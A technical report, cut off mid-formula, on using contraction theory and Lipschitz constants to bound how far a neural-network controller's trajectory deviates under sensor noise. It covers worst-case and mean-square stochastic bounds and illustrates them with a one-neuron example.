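# How far a neural controller deviates under sensor noise: contraction bounds and what can be verified

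## Incremental stability, contraction and Lipschitz constants

A neural controller is a neural network trained to steer a physical system, such as a drone or a chemical reactor, by turning measurements of the system's state into commands. The policy, written π, is the map from measurement to command, and the closed loop is the system together with its policy. Sensors are inexact, so the policy issues slightly wrong commands and the system follows a different path from the one it would have followed with perfect sensors. The deviation is the distance between these two paths. Contraction theory gives an upper limit on the deviation for closed loops in which neighbouring paths converge.

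Contraction theory goes back to Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine brought it into modern control in the 1990s as "contraction analysis". *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) lists eight notions from different literatures that are identical or very close to its central condition, so the same mathematics may appear elsewhere under another name.

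### Two runs of one controller

A system with one state x, one command u and a policy of one neuron is enough to show most of the theory:

dx/dt = x + u, with u = −4 tanh(y).

Here y is the measured state, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Without a command, the state grows exponentially away from zero. The neuron pushes it back with a force that never exceeds 4. If the sensor is perfect, then y = x and the closed loop is dx/dt = x − 4 tanh(x). The right-hand side is zero at x = 0 and at x ≈ ±3.997. Every run that starts between those outer points goes to zero. Beyond them, the neuron's force is too small to bring the state back, so the state diverges.

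Two runs of the controller, started at 3.0 and 3.5, both end at zero, but the gap between them grows from 0.5 to about 1.4 before it closes, because the run from 3.0 sets off at a speed of 0.98 and the run from 3.5 at only 0.49. For runs started at 0.3 and 0.8, the gap shrinks from the first instant. All four runs converge to the same fixed point, so convergence alone is little guide to how a gap changes along the way. Those changes matter for sensor noise, which keeps pushing the real run off the noise-free one. The effects of earlier disturbances fade as new ones arrive if small gaps shrink, but compound if small gaps grow.

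Incremental stability is the property that any two trajectories converge to each other. In its exponential form, as Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, define it, there are positive constants C and c such that any two trajectories x₁ and x₂ satisfy

‖x₁(t) − x₂(t)‖ ≤ C e^(−ct) ‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖.

The constant C leaves room for temporary growth. The pair from 3.0 and 3.5 would need a C of at least 2.8.

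For linear systems, this property is equivalent to convergence to a fixed point. Nonlinear and time-varying systems can have one without the other, and Tsukamoto and colleagues give an example in each direction. Every solution of dx/dt = −x + e^t goes to infinity, so there is no fixed point, yet the gap between any two solutions shrinks at rate 1. Their other example has two states, with dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁² − x₂. Every solution's distance from the origin shrinks at rate 1, but near the point (0, 3), two solutions that differ slightly in x₁ separate at rate 2 and keep separating until x₂ falls below 1.

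Pham, Tabareau and Slotine (2018), in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability*, point out that global exponential incremental stability is a stronger requirement than convergence of all runs to some reference path. By the triangle inequality, the gap between two runs is at most the sum of their distances to that path. If the runs start close together but far from the path, this bound is proportional to their initial distance from the path, whereas incremental stability gives a more useful bound proportional to the initial gap between them.

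### Lipschitz constants, ordinary and one-sided

The Lipschitz constant of a function over a region is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input there. For a function of one variable, it is the largest absolute slope. The one-neuron policy has slope −4 sech²(y), where sech is 1/cosh. The slope is steepest at y = 0, so the policy's Lipschitz constant L_π over all readings is 4. Over readings between 2 and 3, where the neuron is nearly saturated, the constant is only 0.28, so a Lipschitz constant means little without its region.

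For the policy this is the right measure, since it limits how much an error in the reading can change the command. It is the wrong measure for the closed loop because it throws away the sign of the slope. The systems dx/dt = 3x and dx/dt = −3x both have Lipschitz constant 3, and one explodes while the other settles. The one-sided Lipschitz constant keeps the sign. It is the smallest number b, possibly negative, for which

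(x − y)ᵀ(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ b ‖x − y‖²

holds for all pairs of states x and y, where F is the right-hand side of dx/dt = F(x). The left side is half the rate at which the squared distance between two runs is changing when one is at x and the other at y. So b is the fastest rate at which any gap can grow, and a value of −c means that every gap shrinks at rate c or faster. In one dimension b is simply the largest slope, sign included.

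The closed loop of the example has slope 1 − 4 sech²(x). This is −3 at zero and rises towards 1 far away.

| Region | Lipschitz constant | One-sided Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 0.3 | 3 | −2.66 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.8 | 3 | −1.24 |
| \|x\| ≤ 3 | 3 | 0.96 |
| all x | 3 | 1 |

With several states, the slope becomes the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F. The matching quantity for a matrix A is its logarithmic norm, which Davydov and Bullo define as

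μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero from above.

Over a short time h, a small displacement δ between two runs becomes roughly (I + hA)δ, so μ(A) is the largest growth rate of its length. In Euclidean distance, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part (A + Aᵀ)/2. On a convex region, the one-sided Lipschitz constant of F is the largest value of μ over all the Jacobians in the region. Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, proved that the test on pairs of states and the tests on the Jacobian are also equivalent for non-Euclidean distances. Checking derivatives point by point can therefore bound how fast the distance between two runs in the region grows, even when the runs are far apart.

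### The contraction condition

Write the controlled system as dx/dt = f(x, u) with u = π(x). By the chain rule the closed-loop Jacobian is

J = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x),

which is the form that Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, use for neural policies. The closed loop is contracting at rate c in ordinary distance if every eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is at most −c at every state. The set of states on which someone has established this is the contraction region.

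In the example, J = 1 − 4 sech²(x), which is negative when cosh(x) < 2, or |x| is below about 1.32. On the smaller interval |x| ≤ 0.8, contraction is weakest at the edges, where J is about −1.24, so c is about 1.24. Two runs that start 0.5 apart in that interval are at most 0.15 apart one unit of time later.

Song and colleagues interpret the condition as an upper limit on the slope of the policy, which depends heavily on the system. For dx/dt = −x + u the slope must stay below 1, and for dx/dt = −x + 20u below 0.05. Both systems are stable without control, so a policy that ignored its input would satisfy the condition. The running example is unstable without control and needs a slope below −1, so its policy has to react to the measurement, and therefore also to the error in it. If the controller updates only at intervals Δt, the closed-loop slope must also stay above −2/Δt in the approximation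 that Song and colleagues use. With a slope of −3 at zero, the one-neuron controller has to update more often than every 0.67 units of time.

A negative J on an interval guarantees contraction only while the runs stay in that interval. Davydov and Bullo therefore require a convex set, inside the region where the condition holds, that no trajectory leaves. Convexity keeps the straight line between two runs inside the set, so every small piece of the line shrinks. The interval |x| ≤ 0.8 meets these requirements, since at either edge the state moves inward at a speed of 1.86. Contraction cannot hold for all x, because the example has three fixed points, and two runs that sit at different fixed points never approach each other.

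### Distance in a metric

Ordinary distance is often a poor measure of contraction. In the linear system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, every trajectory decays to zero, but a displacement of length 1 in the x₂ direction reaches a length of about 1.5 before decaying, because x₂ feeds into x₁. The symmetric part of the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of +1, so the test fails.

A contraction metric repairs this. It is a positive definite matrix M, possibly varying with the state, that assigns to a small displacement δ the squared length δᵀMδ. The contraction condition becomes

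Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −2cM,

where Ṁ is the rate of change of M along the trajectory and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. With M equal to the identity this is the earlier condition again. For the linear system, M = diag(1, 16) counts displacements in x₂ four times as heavily as those in x₁, and the condition then holds with c = 0.5. Tsukamoto and colleagues also give the converse: if all nearby trajectories converge exponentially, some metric exists in which the system contracts. Finding one for a trained network is the hard part, and a later section takes up the methods.

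A guarantee stated in the metric M must be converted to Euclidean distance before anyone can use it. If the eigenvalues of M always lie between m̲ and m̄, the conversion multiplies the bound by √(m̄/m̲), the square root of the metric condition number. For M = diag(1, 16), the factor is 4.

This factor determines how useful a metric is. Davydov and Bullo cite a result that any system with a locally exponentially stable fixed point contracts, in a suitable metric, throughout the set of states from which runs converge to that point. The limit of 1.32 in the running example therefore applies only to ordinary distance, and another metric can go beyond it. For instance, there is a metric in which the example contracts at rate 3 on the whole of |x| ≤ 3, but the square root of its condition number is about 140. For a starting gap of 0.01, the resulting bound at time zero is roughly 1.4, which is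 too loose to be of much use.

### The bound for a bounded disturbance

Suppose now that something adds an error to the state's rate of change, so that the real run obeys dx/dt = F(x) plus a disturbance of size at most d. Let r be the distance between this run and the undisturbed one. Contraction pulls r down at rate c and the disturbance pushes it up by at most d per unit of time:

dr/dt ≤ −cr + d.

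Solving this gives r(t) ≤ r(0)e^(−ct) + (d/c)(1 − e^(−ct)). The starting gap fades and a lasting deviation of at most d/c remains. In a metric, as Tsukamoto and colleagues prove by integrating along a path between the two runs, the lasting deviation is at most

(d/c) × √(m̄/m̲).

Davydov and Bullo give a version for disturbances that enter through an input. If one unit of input changes the state's rate of change by at most ℓ, then d is ℓ times the size of the input error, and the limit is ℓ/c per unit of error. Sensor noise enters this way, through the policy. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues show in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* that the same ratio ℓ/c limits how far the fixed point can move when a constant input changes.

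The linear system above shows the trade-off between rate and condition number. With diag(1, 16), the bound is 8d. With diag(1, 64), the rate improves to 0.75, but the conversion factor doubles to 8 and the bound worsens to 10.7d. A constant push can shift that system by 4.2d, so even the better metric gives a bound nearly twice as large as this shift.

In the running example, a disturbance of at most 0.5 on |x| ≤ 0.8 gives a limit of 0.5/1.24, or 0.40. The disturbed run cannot leave the interval, because the inward speed at the edge is 1.86. A constant push of 0.5 moves the resting point only to 0.17. The limit is loose mainly because it uses the rate at the edge for a run that spends its time near the middle. If both runs start within |x| ≤ 0.3, the rate there is 2.66 and the limit falls to 0.19. Using the formula without checking the region is more dangerous, because the true deviation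 can exceed the limit. To the right of zero, the undisturbed closed loop moves inward at a speed of at most 2.15, at x = 1.32, so a constant outward push of 2.2 sends the state to infinity. With c = 1.24, the formula would still give a limit of 1.8.

### Random disturbances

The bound assumes that the disturbance has a maximum size, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. The usual model for such noise is the Wiener process W(t). Higham's *An Algorithmic Introduction to Numerical Simulation of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2001) defines it as a continuous random path that meets three conditions: it starts at zero, its change over any stretch of time is Gaussian with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the stretch, and its changes over separate stretches are independent. The typical change is therefore 0.1 over 0.01 units of time and 0.01 over 0.0001 units. The ratio of change to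 time grows without limit as the stretch gets shorter, so the path has no derivative and we can't add "dW/dt" to the right-hand side of an equation. A stochastic differential equation uses increments instead. It has the form dx = F(x) dt + G dW, which is shorthand for an integral equation, and G sets the strength of the noise. To simulate it, one takes small steps of length Δt and at each step adds F(x)Δt plus G√Δt times a fresh standard Gaussian number to x. Two such runs never converge, because new noise keeps arriving, but a theorem of Pham and colleagues shows that the contraction rate still limits their mean-square distance. The report returns to this theorem once the sensor noise is in the model.

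## Writing sensor noise into the closed-loop model

To bound a controller's deviation, the analyst first has to write the noise into the equation of the closed loop. Process noise, such as wind on a drone, acts on the state directly. Sensor noise v changes only the reading, from x to x + v, so it reaches the state through the policy:

dx/dt = f(x, π(x + v)).

A small sensor error v changes the command by about (∂π/∂x)v and the state's rate of change by about (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x)v, where ∂π/∂x is the policy's local slope and ∂f/∂u is the input matrix. The noise gain ℓ is the largest change in that rate per unit of sensor noise. It is at most the norm of the input matrix times the policy's Lipschitz constant L_π.

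In the one-neuron controller, the input matrix is 1 and the policy is steepest at zero, with slope −4, so ℓ = 4. A reading error of 0.1 shifts the rate of change by 0.4 near zero, but by only about 0.004 at x = 3, where the neuron is saturated. A gust of strength 0.1 shifts it by 0.1 in both places.

Confusing the two kinds of noise can produce a false guarantee. Suppose an analyst uses the reading error of 0.1 as the disturbance d in the bound d/c. The rate c = 1.24 holds on |x| ≤ 0.8, so the bound is 0.08. But if the sensor always reads 0.1 too low, the loop comes to rest at 0.133 instead of zero, which exceeds the bound.

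Much of the published theory models noise as acting on the state. *ContractionPPO* (2026), which trains a walking robot, applies a bounded disturbance to the state, while the policy reads an exact function of the state. *Neural Stochastic Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control and Estimation* (2020) adds white noise to the state. Such results cover sensor noise only after the analyst has converted it into an equivalent disturbance that includes the gain. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) combines sensor noise and unmodelled dynamics into one disturbance per time step, which is sound as long as the disturbance's assumed size includes the gain.

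### Errors with a definite value at each moment

The weakest assumption about a sensor is that its error never exceeds some size v̄. This assumption covers rounding, a constant offset and deliberate tampering within that limit. The resulting bound holds with certainty, but it must allow for the worst possible sequence of errors.

A digital controller reads its sensors at intervals Δt, so another natural model gives each reading an independent random error. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, study independent noise that acts on the state at each step and is sub-Gaussian. Their definition says that a random vector w is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if it has mean zero and

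E exp(λ⟨e, w⟩) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

for every number λ and every unit vector e. In other words, the tails of w are no heavier in any direction than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which is the scale of w. Gaussian noise qualifies, and so does any zero-mean noise of limited size.

When errors are independent, their effect depends on the sampling interval as well as their size, because errors in quick succession largely cancel. If each reading in the running example has an error with standard deviation 0.1, the state near zero fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.016 for Δt = 0.01, but only 0.0016 for Δt = 0.0001. Assuming independence at a high sampling rate can therefore make the effect of almost any sensor's noise appear negligible.

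Errors that persist over many readings cancel much less. The standard model for them is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random path that keeps returning towards zero:

dv = −(v/τ) dt + s√(2/τ) dW.

Here s is the long-run standard deviation of the error and τ is the error's correlation time, so two errors a time h apart have correlation e^(−h/τ). This noise has a definite value at every moment and a continuous path. For each path, the closed loop is therefore an ordinary differential equation with a time-varying input, and the usual rules of calculus apply. *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2018) uses the term "random differential equations" for equations with such regular noise, to distinguish them from the stochastic differential equations that white noise requires.

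Kawano, Betteti and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Input-to-State Stability and Equilibrium Tracking for Stochastic Contracting Dynamics*, prove bounds for inputs with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise. They use the same constant c for the noise's decay rate and the contraction rate, so the theorems apply directly only if the noise decays no faster than the closed loop contracts. Noise from a fast sensor may decay too quickly to meet this condition. They also treat the Jacobi diffusion, a similar process that stays within fixed limits and so suits a sensor whose error has a known range.

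### White noise and nonlinear policies

The fourth model is white noise, the formal derivative dW/dt of the Wiener process. Since the Wiener path has no derivative, white noise has no value at any instant, only an integral over each time interval. That integral is enough to define dx = F(x) dt + G dW, where the noise enters linearly. A nonlinear network acts on the input's value at each instant, so tanh(x + dW/dt) is undefined.

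If white noise is fed directly into the simulated controller, the results depend on the time step. The average of white noise of strength g over a step of length Δt has standard deviation g/√Δt. For g = 0.1, this is 1 at a step of 0.01 and 10 at a step of 0.0001. At the shorter step, nearly every reading saturates the neuron, so the command is close to −4 or 4 almost regardless of the state. The average command then has a slope of only −0.32 at zero. This system needs a slope below −1 to be stable, so refining the time step is enough to make the simulated controller fail.

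If each error instead keeps the same standard deviation as the time step shrinks, the fluctuations average out and the simulation converges to deterministic behaviour, as Sabin-Miller and Abrams (2022) note in *Modeling and analysis of systems with nonlinear functional dependence on random quantities*. They propose replacing an equation that has noise inside a nonlinear function with a stochastic differential equation. The coefficient of dt is the mean of the noisy right-hand side, and the coefficient of dW is its standard deviation, scaled by a factor that depends on a choice of time scale. They present this as a definition, not a theorem. For a sensor with independent errors every Δt, the matching dW coefficient is the standard deviation times √Δt.

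A more common way to use white noise is to linearise the policy while the error still has a finite size, and only then to replace the error by white noise. This gives

dx = f(x, π(x)) dt + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x) g dW,

with g = s√Δt for independent errors and g = s√(2τ) for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise. In the running example, the factor in front of dW is −4 sech²(x)g, so the model keeps the essential feature that sensor noise matters most where the policy is steep.

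The approximation needs noise that is small and fast. The error must be small enough that the policy is nearly linear over the range of the error. The noise must also have a correlation time much shorter than the system's own time scales, as *Colored noise in oscillators* (2019) states. *Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) points out that the same noise can therefore count as white for one system but not for one that responds faster. The one-neuron loop has a time scale of about a third of a unit near zero, so white noise is a fair model for τ = 0.01 and a poor one for τ = 1.

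The strength of the noise now depends on the state, so the analyst has to choose between the Itô and Stratonovich conventions for stochastic integrals. The Stratonovich convention is the natural limit for noise with a short correlation time. In one dimension, it amounts to adding ½G·(dG/dx) to the dt term of the Itô equation. In the running example, this addition is negligible, at less than 0.001 for s = 0.1 and τ = 0.01. If the network is built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on. These jumps violate the assumption in Pham and colleagues' theorem on white noise that the noise strength is Lipschitz in the state.

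### Two ways to split the noisy dynamics

Let x be the state under sensor noise v, x̄ the state without noise, and F(x, v) = f(x, π(x + v)) the closed-loop dynamics. The gap x − x̄ changes at the rate F(x, v) − F(x̄, 0). To bound the gap, we add and subtract an intermediate term that splits this difference into a part that contraction bounds and a part that the noise gain bounds. The split depends on which term we choose.

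One can hold the noise value fixed while changing the state:

F(x, v) − F(x̄, 0) = [F(x, v) − F(x̄, v)] + [F(x̄, v) − F(x̄, 0)].

The first bracket compares two states under the same error v. It shrinks the gap if the loop contracts in x for every fixed value of v. The loop's Jacobian contains the policy's slope at the measured state x + v, so the loop must contract with the slope evaluated there. The second bracket is at most ℓ‖v‖ and involves the slope only near the noise-free run, which the analyst can compute in advance.

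Alternatively, one can treat the change in command as a disturbance added to the noise-free loop:

F(x, v) − F(x̄, 0) = [F(x, 0) − F(x̄, 0)] + [F(x, v) − F(x, 0)].

Now the first bracket contains no noise, so only the noise-free loop has to contract. The second bracket is again at most ℓ‖v‖, with the policy's slope taken along the real run.

For the running example with errors up to 0.1, holding the noise fixed means checking contraction at readings up to 0.9 instead of 0.8. This lowers the contraction rate from 1.24 to 0.95 and raises the bound on the deviation from 0.32 to 0.42. Gaussian noise can push the reading past 1.32, where the policy is too flat for contraction, so no positive rate holds for every v. The added-disturbance split avoids this problem because its contraction condition does not involve v.

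Published theorems differ in which of these conditions they use. Tsukamoto and colleagues require contraction only of the undisturbed system and allow the disturbance to depend on the state of the disturbed run, which is what the added-disturbance split requires. Kawano and colleagues require contraction at every value of the input. Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, also assume a bound that holds for every input, but their bound is on the growth rate of gaps and need not be negative.

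| Work | How the noise enters | Condition on the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Tsukamoto and colleagues | Disturbance of limited size, or white noise, on the state | Undisturbed system contracts |
| Pham and colleagues | White noise on the state | Noise-free system contracts |
| Kawano and colleagues | Noise on an input and on the state | System contracts at every input value |
| Jafarpour and colleagues | White noise on the state | Growth rate has a bound at every input value |
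| Liu and colleagues | Independent sub-Gaussian noise on the state at each step | Step map is Lipschitz at every input value |

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert controller, uses a local version of the added-disturbance condition. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024) assume that the deviation is at most a constant γ times the largest perturbation so far, as long as every perturbation stays below a threshold κ. The running example needs such a threshold because a constant sensor offset of more than about 2.15 leaves the loop with no resting point near zero, and the state can grow without bound.

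### The bound for errors of limited size

The added-disturbance split turns sensor noise into a disturbance of size at most ℓv̄. Substituting d = ℓv̄ into the earlier bound for a bounded disturbance gives a lasting deviation of at most ℓv̄/c in ordinary distance, times the usual conversion factor if the loop contracts in another metric.

For the one-neuron controller with |v| ≤ 0.1, the noise gain is 4 and the contraction rate on |x| ≤ 0.8 is 1.24. If both runs start from the same state, they never differ by more than 4 × 0.1/1.24, or about 0.32. For a digital controller, Tsukamoto and colleagues show that if each step multiplies the gap between runs by at most α < 1 and adds at most d̄, the lasting deviation is at most d̄/(1 − α) in ordinary distance. With Δt = 0.01 and the update x + Δt·(dx/dt), α is 0.9876 and d̄ is 0.004, so the bound is again about 0.32.

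This calculation used a rate that holds only on |x| ≤ 0.8, so the analyst still has to show that both runs stay there. Suppose they start within 0.3 of zero. The noise-free run moves inward, so it stays within 0.3. The bound applies to the real run until it leaves |x| ≤ 0.8, and up to then keeps it within 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 of zero. The real run therefore can't reach 0.8, which it would have to do before leaving. A direct check also shows that it can't leave at x = 0.8, because the state there moves inward at a speed of 1.62 even under the most harmful error, which makes the sensor read 0.7.

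In several dimensions, the path between the two runs matters as well. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) designs controllers that track a reference trajectory, and uses a tube of fixed radius to keep the whole path between the system's trajectory and the reference inside the contraction region.

The limit of 0.32 is about 2.4 times the 0.133 that a constant offset produces, again because the limit uses the rate at the edge of the interval. Since the runs stay within 0.62, the analyst can use the rate on that smaller interval, about 1.77, which lowers the limit to 0.23. Repeating the step lowers it to 0.18. The formula gives 0.133 with the rate of 3 at zero, so it is almost exact for a small persistent error near the resting point.

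### Biased commands and the averaged policy

A sensor error with mean zero need not produce a command error with mean zero. If the policy is curved, errors in one direction change the command more than errors in the other. Expanding the policy to second order for a single reading with noise variance s² gives

E π(x + v) ≈ π(x) + ½s²π″(x).

So the average command is off by about half the noise variance times the second derivative of the controller's response. This formula is exact for a cubic response −(x + v)³ with Gaussian noise v of standard deviation s, for which Sabin-Miller and Abrams find a mean of −x³ − 3s²x.

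In the running example at x = 0.8, noise with s = 0.1 changes the average command from −2.656 to −2.641, which makes the controller slightly weaker. This bias never exceeds about 0.015, and the contraction bound limits the resulting deviation to about 0.012. The bias vanishes at x = 0 because tanh is symmetric. Faster sampling averages out the random part of the error but not the bias, so with very frequent readings the bias can dominate while the state is away from zero. The linearised white-noise model omits the bias.

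The second-order formula assumes a smooth policy. At the point where a ReLU unit switches on, Gaussian noise with standard deviation s raises the unit's average output by about 0.4s. This bias is proportional to s rather than s², so for small noise it is much larger than the formula suggests.

The bias becomes easier to handle if one puts it into the policy. The averaged policy is

π̄(x) = E π(x + v),

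the mean command that the controller issues at state x. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) uses the same construction, known as randomized smoothing, to remove kinks from an expert controller before a network learns to imitate it. There the designer chooses the noise. With a noisy sensor, the averaging happens whether or not anyone wants it. The averaged command differs from the original by at most L_π times the mean size of the error.

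Both that work and Pfrommer and colleagues warn that averaging can also destroy stability. The slope of π̄ is the average of the policy's slope over the noise. In the running example, noise with s = 0.1 barely changes the slope at zero, and the contraction rate there falls only from 3 to 2.96. But once s exceeds about 3, the average slope at zero rises above −1, and the averaged loop is no longer stable there. An analyst who works with π̄ therefore has to check contraction for the loop with π̄, not just the loop with π.

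The command now splits into π̄(x) and a remainder π(x + v) − π̄(x). If the errors are independent from one reading to the next, the remainder has mean zero at every state. This fails for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, because the present error is correlated with earlier errors, which have influenced the current state. The split is also simplest when the command enters the system linearly, as in the running example. Otherwise the analyst has to average the whole right-hand side f(x, π(x + v)), not just the policy.

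If the sensor errors are Gaussian with standard deviation s in each coordinate and independent across coordinates, the remainder is also sub-Gaussian. The error vector is v = sz, where z has independent standard Gaussian entries, so the command's component in any direction is a function of z with Lipschitz constant at most L_π·s. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that a Lipschitz function of z is sub-Gaussian about its mean, a result known as Gaussian concentration. *Dimension-Free Bounds for Generalized First-Order Methods via Gaussian Coupling* (2025) states that the variance proxy is the square of the Lipschitz constant. The remainder therefore has scale at most L_π·s, which grows with the number of sensor readings only if L_π does.

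In the running example with s = 0.1, the scale is at most 0.4 in the command, or 0.004 in the state per step of 0.01. The remainder then resembles the noise that Liu and colleagues add at each step, except that its distribution depends on the current state. Their mean-square argument uses independence only to make the product of the noise and the existing gap average to zero, and a remainder with mean zero at every state also does this.

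## Bounding the mean-square deviation

Unlike the worst-case bound ℓv̄/c, a bound on the average squared deviation can apply to Gaussian noise and account for the cancellation between independent errors. The square root of the average squared deviation, called the root-mean-square (RMS) deviation, is in the same units as the state.

### The stochastic contraction theorem

Pham and colleagues study the stochastic differential equation dx = F(x) dt + G(x) dW. They assume that the noise-free system contracts at rate c in Euclidean distance and that the noise intensity tr(GᵀG), the sum of the squared entries of G, never exceeds a constant C. Two runs p and q are driven by independent Wiener processes W₁ and W₂, and δ = p − q is the gap between them. In the proof, they track the average of ‖δ‖² over time.

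In ordinary calculus, ‖δ‖² changes by 2δᵀdδ over a short time dt, because the square of dδ is too small to matter. A Wiener process typically changes by √dt in that time, so the square of its change is of order dt and has to stay in the equation. Itô's formula is the chain rule with this extra term. Here it gives

d‖δ‖² = 2δᵀ(F(p) − F(q)) dt + [tr(G(p)ᵀG(p)) + tr(G(q)ᵀG(q))] dt + 2δᵀ(G(p) dW₁ − G(q) dW₂).

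The last term has mean zero because future noise is independent of the current state. The middle term is at most 2C dt. It is positive even though the noise has no average direction, for the same reason that a random walk gets further from its starting point on average.

Contraction limits the first term. The one-sided Lipschitz constant of F is at most −c, so 2δᵀ(F(p) − F(q)) ≤ −2c‖δ‖². With m(t) for the mean of ‖δ‖² at time t, the three terms together give

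dm/dt ≤ −2cm + 2C.

Integrating this gives

m(t) ≤ m(0)e^(−2ct) + (C/c)(1 − e^(−2ct)).

The effect of the initial gap decays at rate 2c because the distance is squared. Once it has decayed, the mean-square distance between the two noisy runs is at most C/c. If q is the noise-free run, it contributes no noise term, so 2C becomes C and the mean-square deviation from q is at most C/(2c).

Neither limit can be improved in general, because the linear system dx = −cx dt + σ dW, for which C = σ², reaches both. Pham and colleagues solve this system exactly and find that each run settles into a Gaussian distribution with variance σ²/(2c), while the difference between two independent runs has variance σ²/c.

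For sensor noise, G is the input matrix times the policy's slope times the noise strength g. If each sensor has independent noise of strength g, no singular value of G exceeds ℓg, so C is at most ℓ²g² times the rank of G. The rank cannot exceed the number of commands, so a policy with one command has C ≤ ℓ²g² however many sensors it reads, provided that ℓ is a bound for all the sensors jointly.

In the running example, suppose each reading has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1 and readings come every 0.01 units of time. Then g = 0.1 × √0.01 = 0.01, the noise strength is at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and C = 0.0016. With the rate of 1.24 on |x| ≤ 0.8, the RMS deviation is at most √(0.0016/2.48), about 0.025. The worst-case bound for errors of up to 0.1 was 0.32, almost thirteen times as large. Using the rate of 3 at zero gives 0.016, which is the actual fluctuation near the resting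 point.

For a digital controller, the deviation can be bounded without the white-noise approximation. *Stochastic Contraction in Riemannian Metrics* (Pham and Slotine, 2013) also covers discrete-time systems. If each step multiplies the squared gap by at most μ < 1 and adds independent noise with mean square at most D, the long-run mean-square deviation from the noise-free run is at most D/(1 − μ) in ordinary distance. In the example, μ = 0.9876² and D = 0.004², and this bound differs from the continuous-time one by less than 1 per cent.

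These numbers use a contraction rate that holds only on |x| ≤ 0.8, but the theorem requires contraction everywhere. Gaussian noise will eventually carry the state out of any bounded interval, and in the running example it will eventually push the state past 3.997, where the state diverges. The true mean-square deviation therefore has no limit as time goes to infinity. With noise this weak, however, such an escape would take far longer than any controller runs.

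We can get a valid statement by replacing F outside |x| ≤ 0.8 with straight lines of slope −1.24. The altered loop contracts everywhere and satisfies the bound of 0.025. Its runs match those of the real loop until the noisy run first leaves the interval, and the next section bounds the probability of leaving.

### Independent and shared noise

The limit C/c stays above zero however long two noisy runs continue, because contraction becomes very weak as the runs get close together, while the two noise sources still push them apart at full strength. When the mean-square distance is below C/c, noise can increase it faster than contraction reduces it.

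If both runs receive the same noise, the noise term in the gap becomes (G(p) − G(q)) dW. For a G that does not depend on the state, this is zero, and the gap shrinks at rate c in every single run. This happens when a simulation replays one recorded noise signal from two starting points. For a state-dependent G with Lipschitz constant L_G, Itô's formula gives

dm/dt ≤ (−2c + L_G²)m,

so the mean-square gap still goes to zero if L_G² < 2c. In the running example, the noise strength 0.04 sech²(x) has a slope of at most 0.031. The square of this is about 0.001, so two copies of the controller with the same sensor errors converge almost as fast as two noise-free ones.

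Kawano and colleagues show that the long-run behaviour of a noisy run does not depend on where it starts. They apply the same state-independent noise to two runs with different starting distributions. Because the runs converge, their distributions also converge, at rate c in the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between the points of two distributions when they are paired as closely as possible. If the input and noise strength are constant, the distributions of all runs converge to the same unique distribution.

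Shared noise cannot remove the deviation from the noise-free run, because that run has no noise to cancel the sensor's. Two runs with independent noise are further apart in mean square than either is from the noise-free run, because their random errors add. In a linear system the mean-square distance between them is twice the mean-square deviation, so an engineer who measures it from repeated runs should halve it before comparing it with C/(2c).

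### Metrics that vary with the state

The loop may contract only in a metric M other than ordinary distance. In the simplest case, M does not depend on the state, and the same proof works with δᵀMδ in place of ‖δ‖². C is then an upper bound on tr(GᵀMG), as Pham and colleagues define it, and dividing the resulting bound by m̲, the smallest eigenvalue of M, gives a bound on the mean of ‖δ‖².

This weighted trace accounts for the direction of the noise. The system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ contracts at rate 0.5 in the metric diag(1, 16). Noise of strength σ in x₁ alone has weighted intensity σ², which gives a mean-square bound of σ²; the exact value is 0.5σ². The same noise in x₂ alone has weighted intensity 16σ², which gives a bound of 16σ²; the exact value is 4.5σ². Multiplying by the full condition number instead would give 16σ² in both cases.

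Some systems do not contract in any constant metric. Pham and Slotine give the example of an observer, a program that estimates a system's state from measurements, which contracts at rate 0.24 in a metric that varies with the state. With such a metric, noise that moves the state also changes the metric used to measure the gap. By Itô's formula, the second derivative of the metric M adds a term to the average squared length, and the first derivative adds another through its product with the noise. These terms can be positive even where the deterministic contraction condition holds.

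Tsukamoto and Chung (2020), in *Robust Controller Design for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems via Convex Optimization*, handle the extra terms by assuming bounds on them. Let m′ and m″ bound the first and second derivatives of the entries of M, let m̲ and m̄ bound its eigenvalues, and let g₁ and g₂ bound the noise strengths of the two runs, where strength means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The contraction rate then falls from c to

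γ = c − ((g₁² + g₂²)/(2m̲))(εm′ + m″/2),

and the lasting mean-square distance is at most

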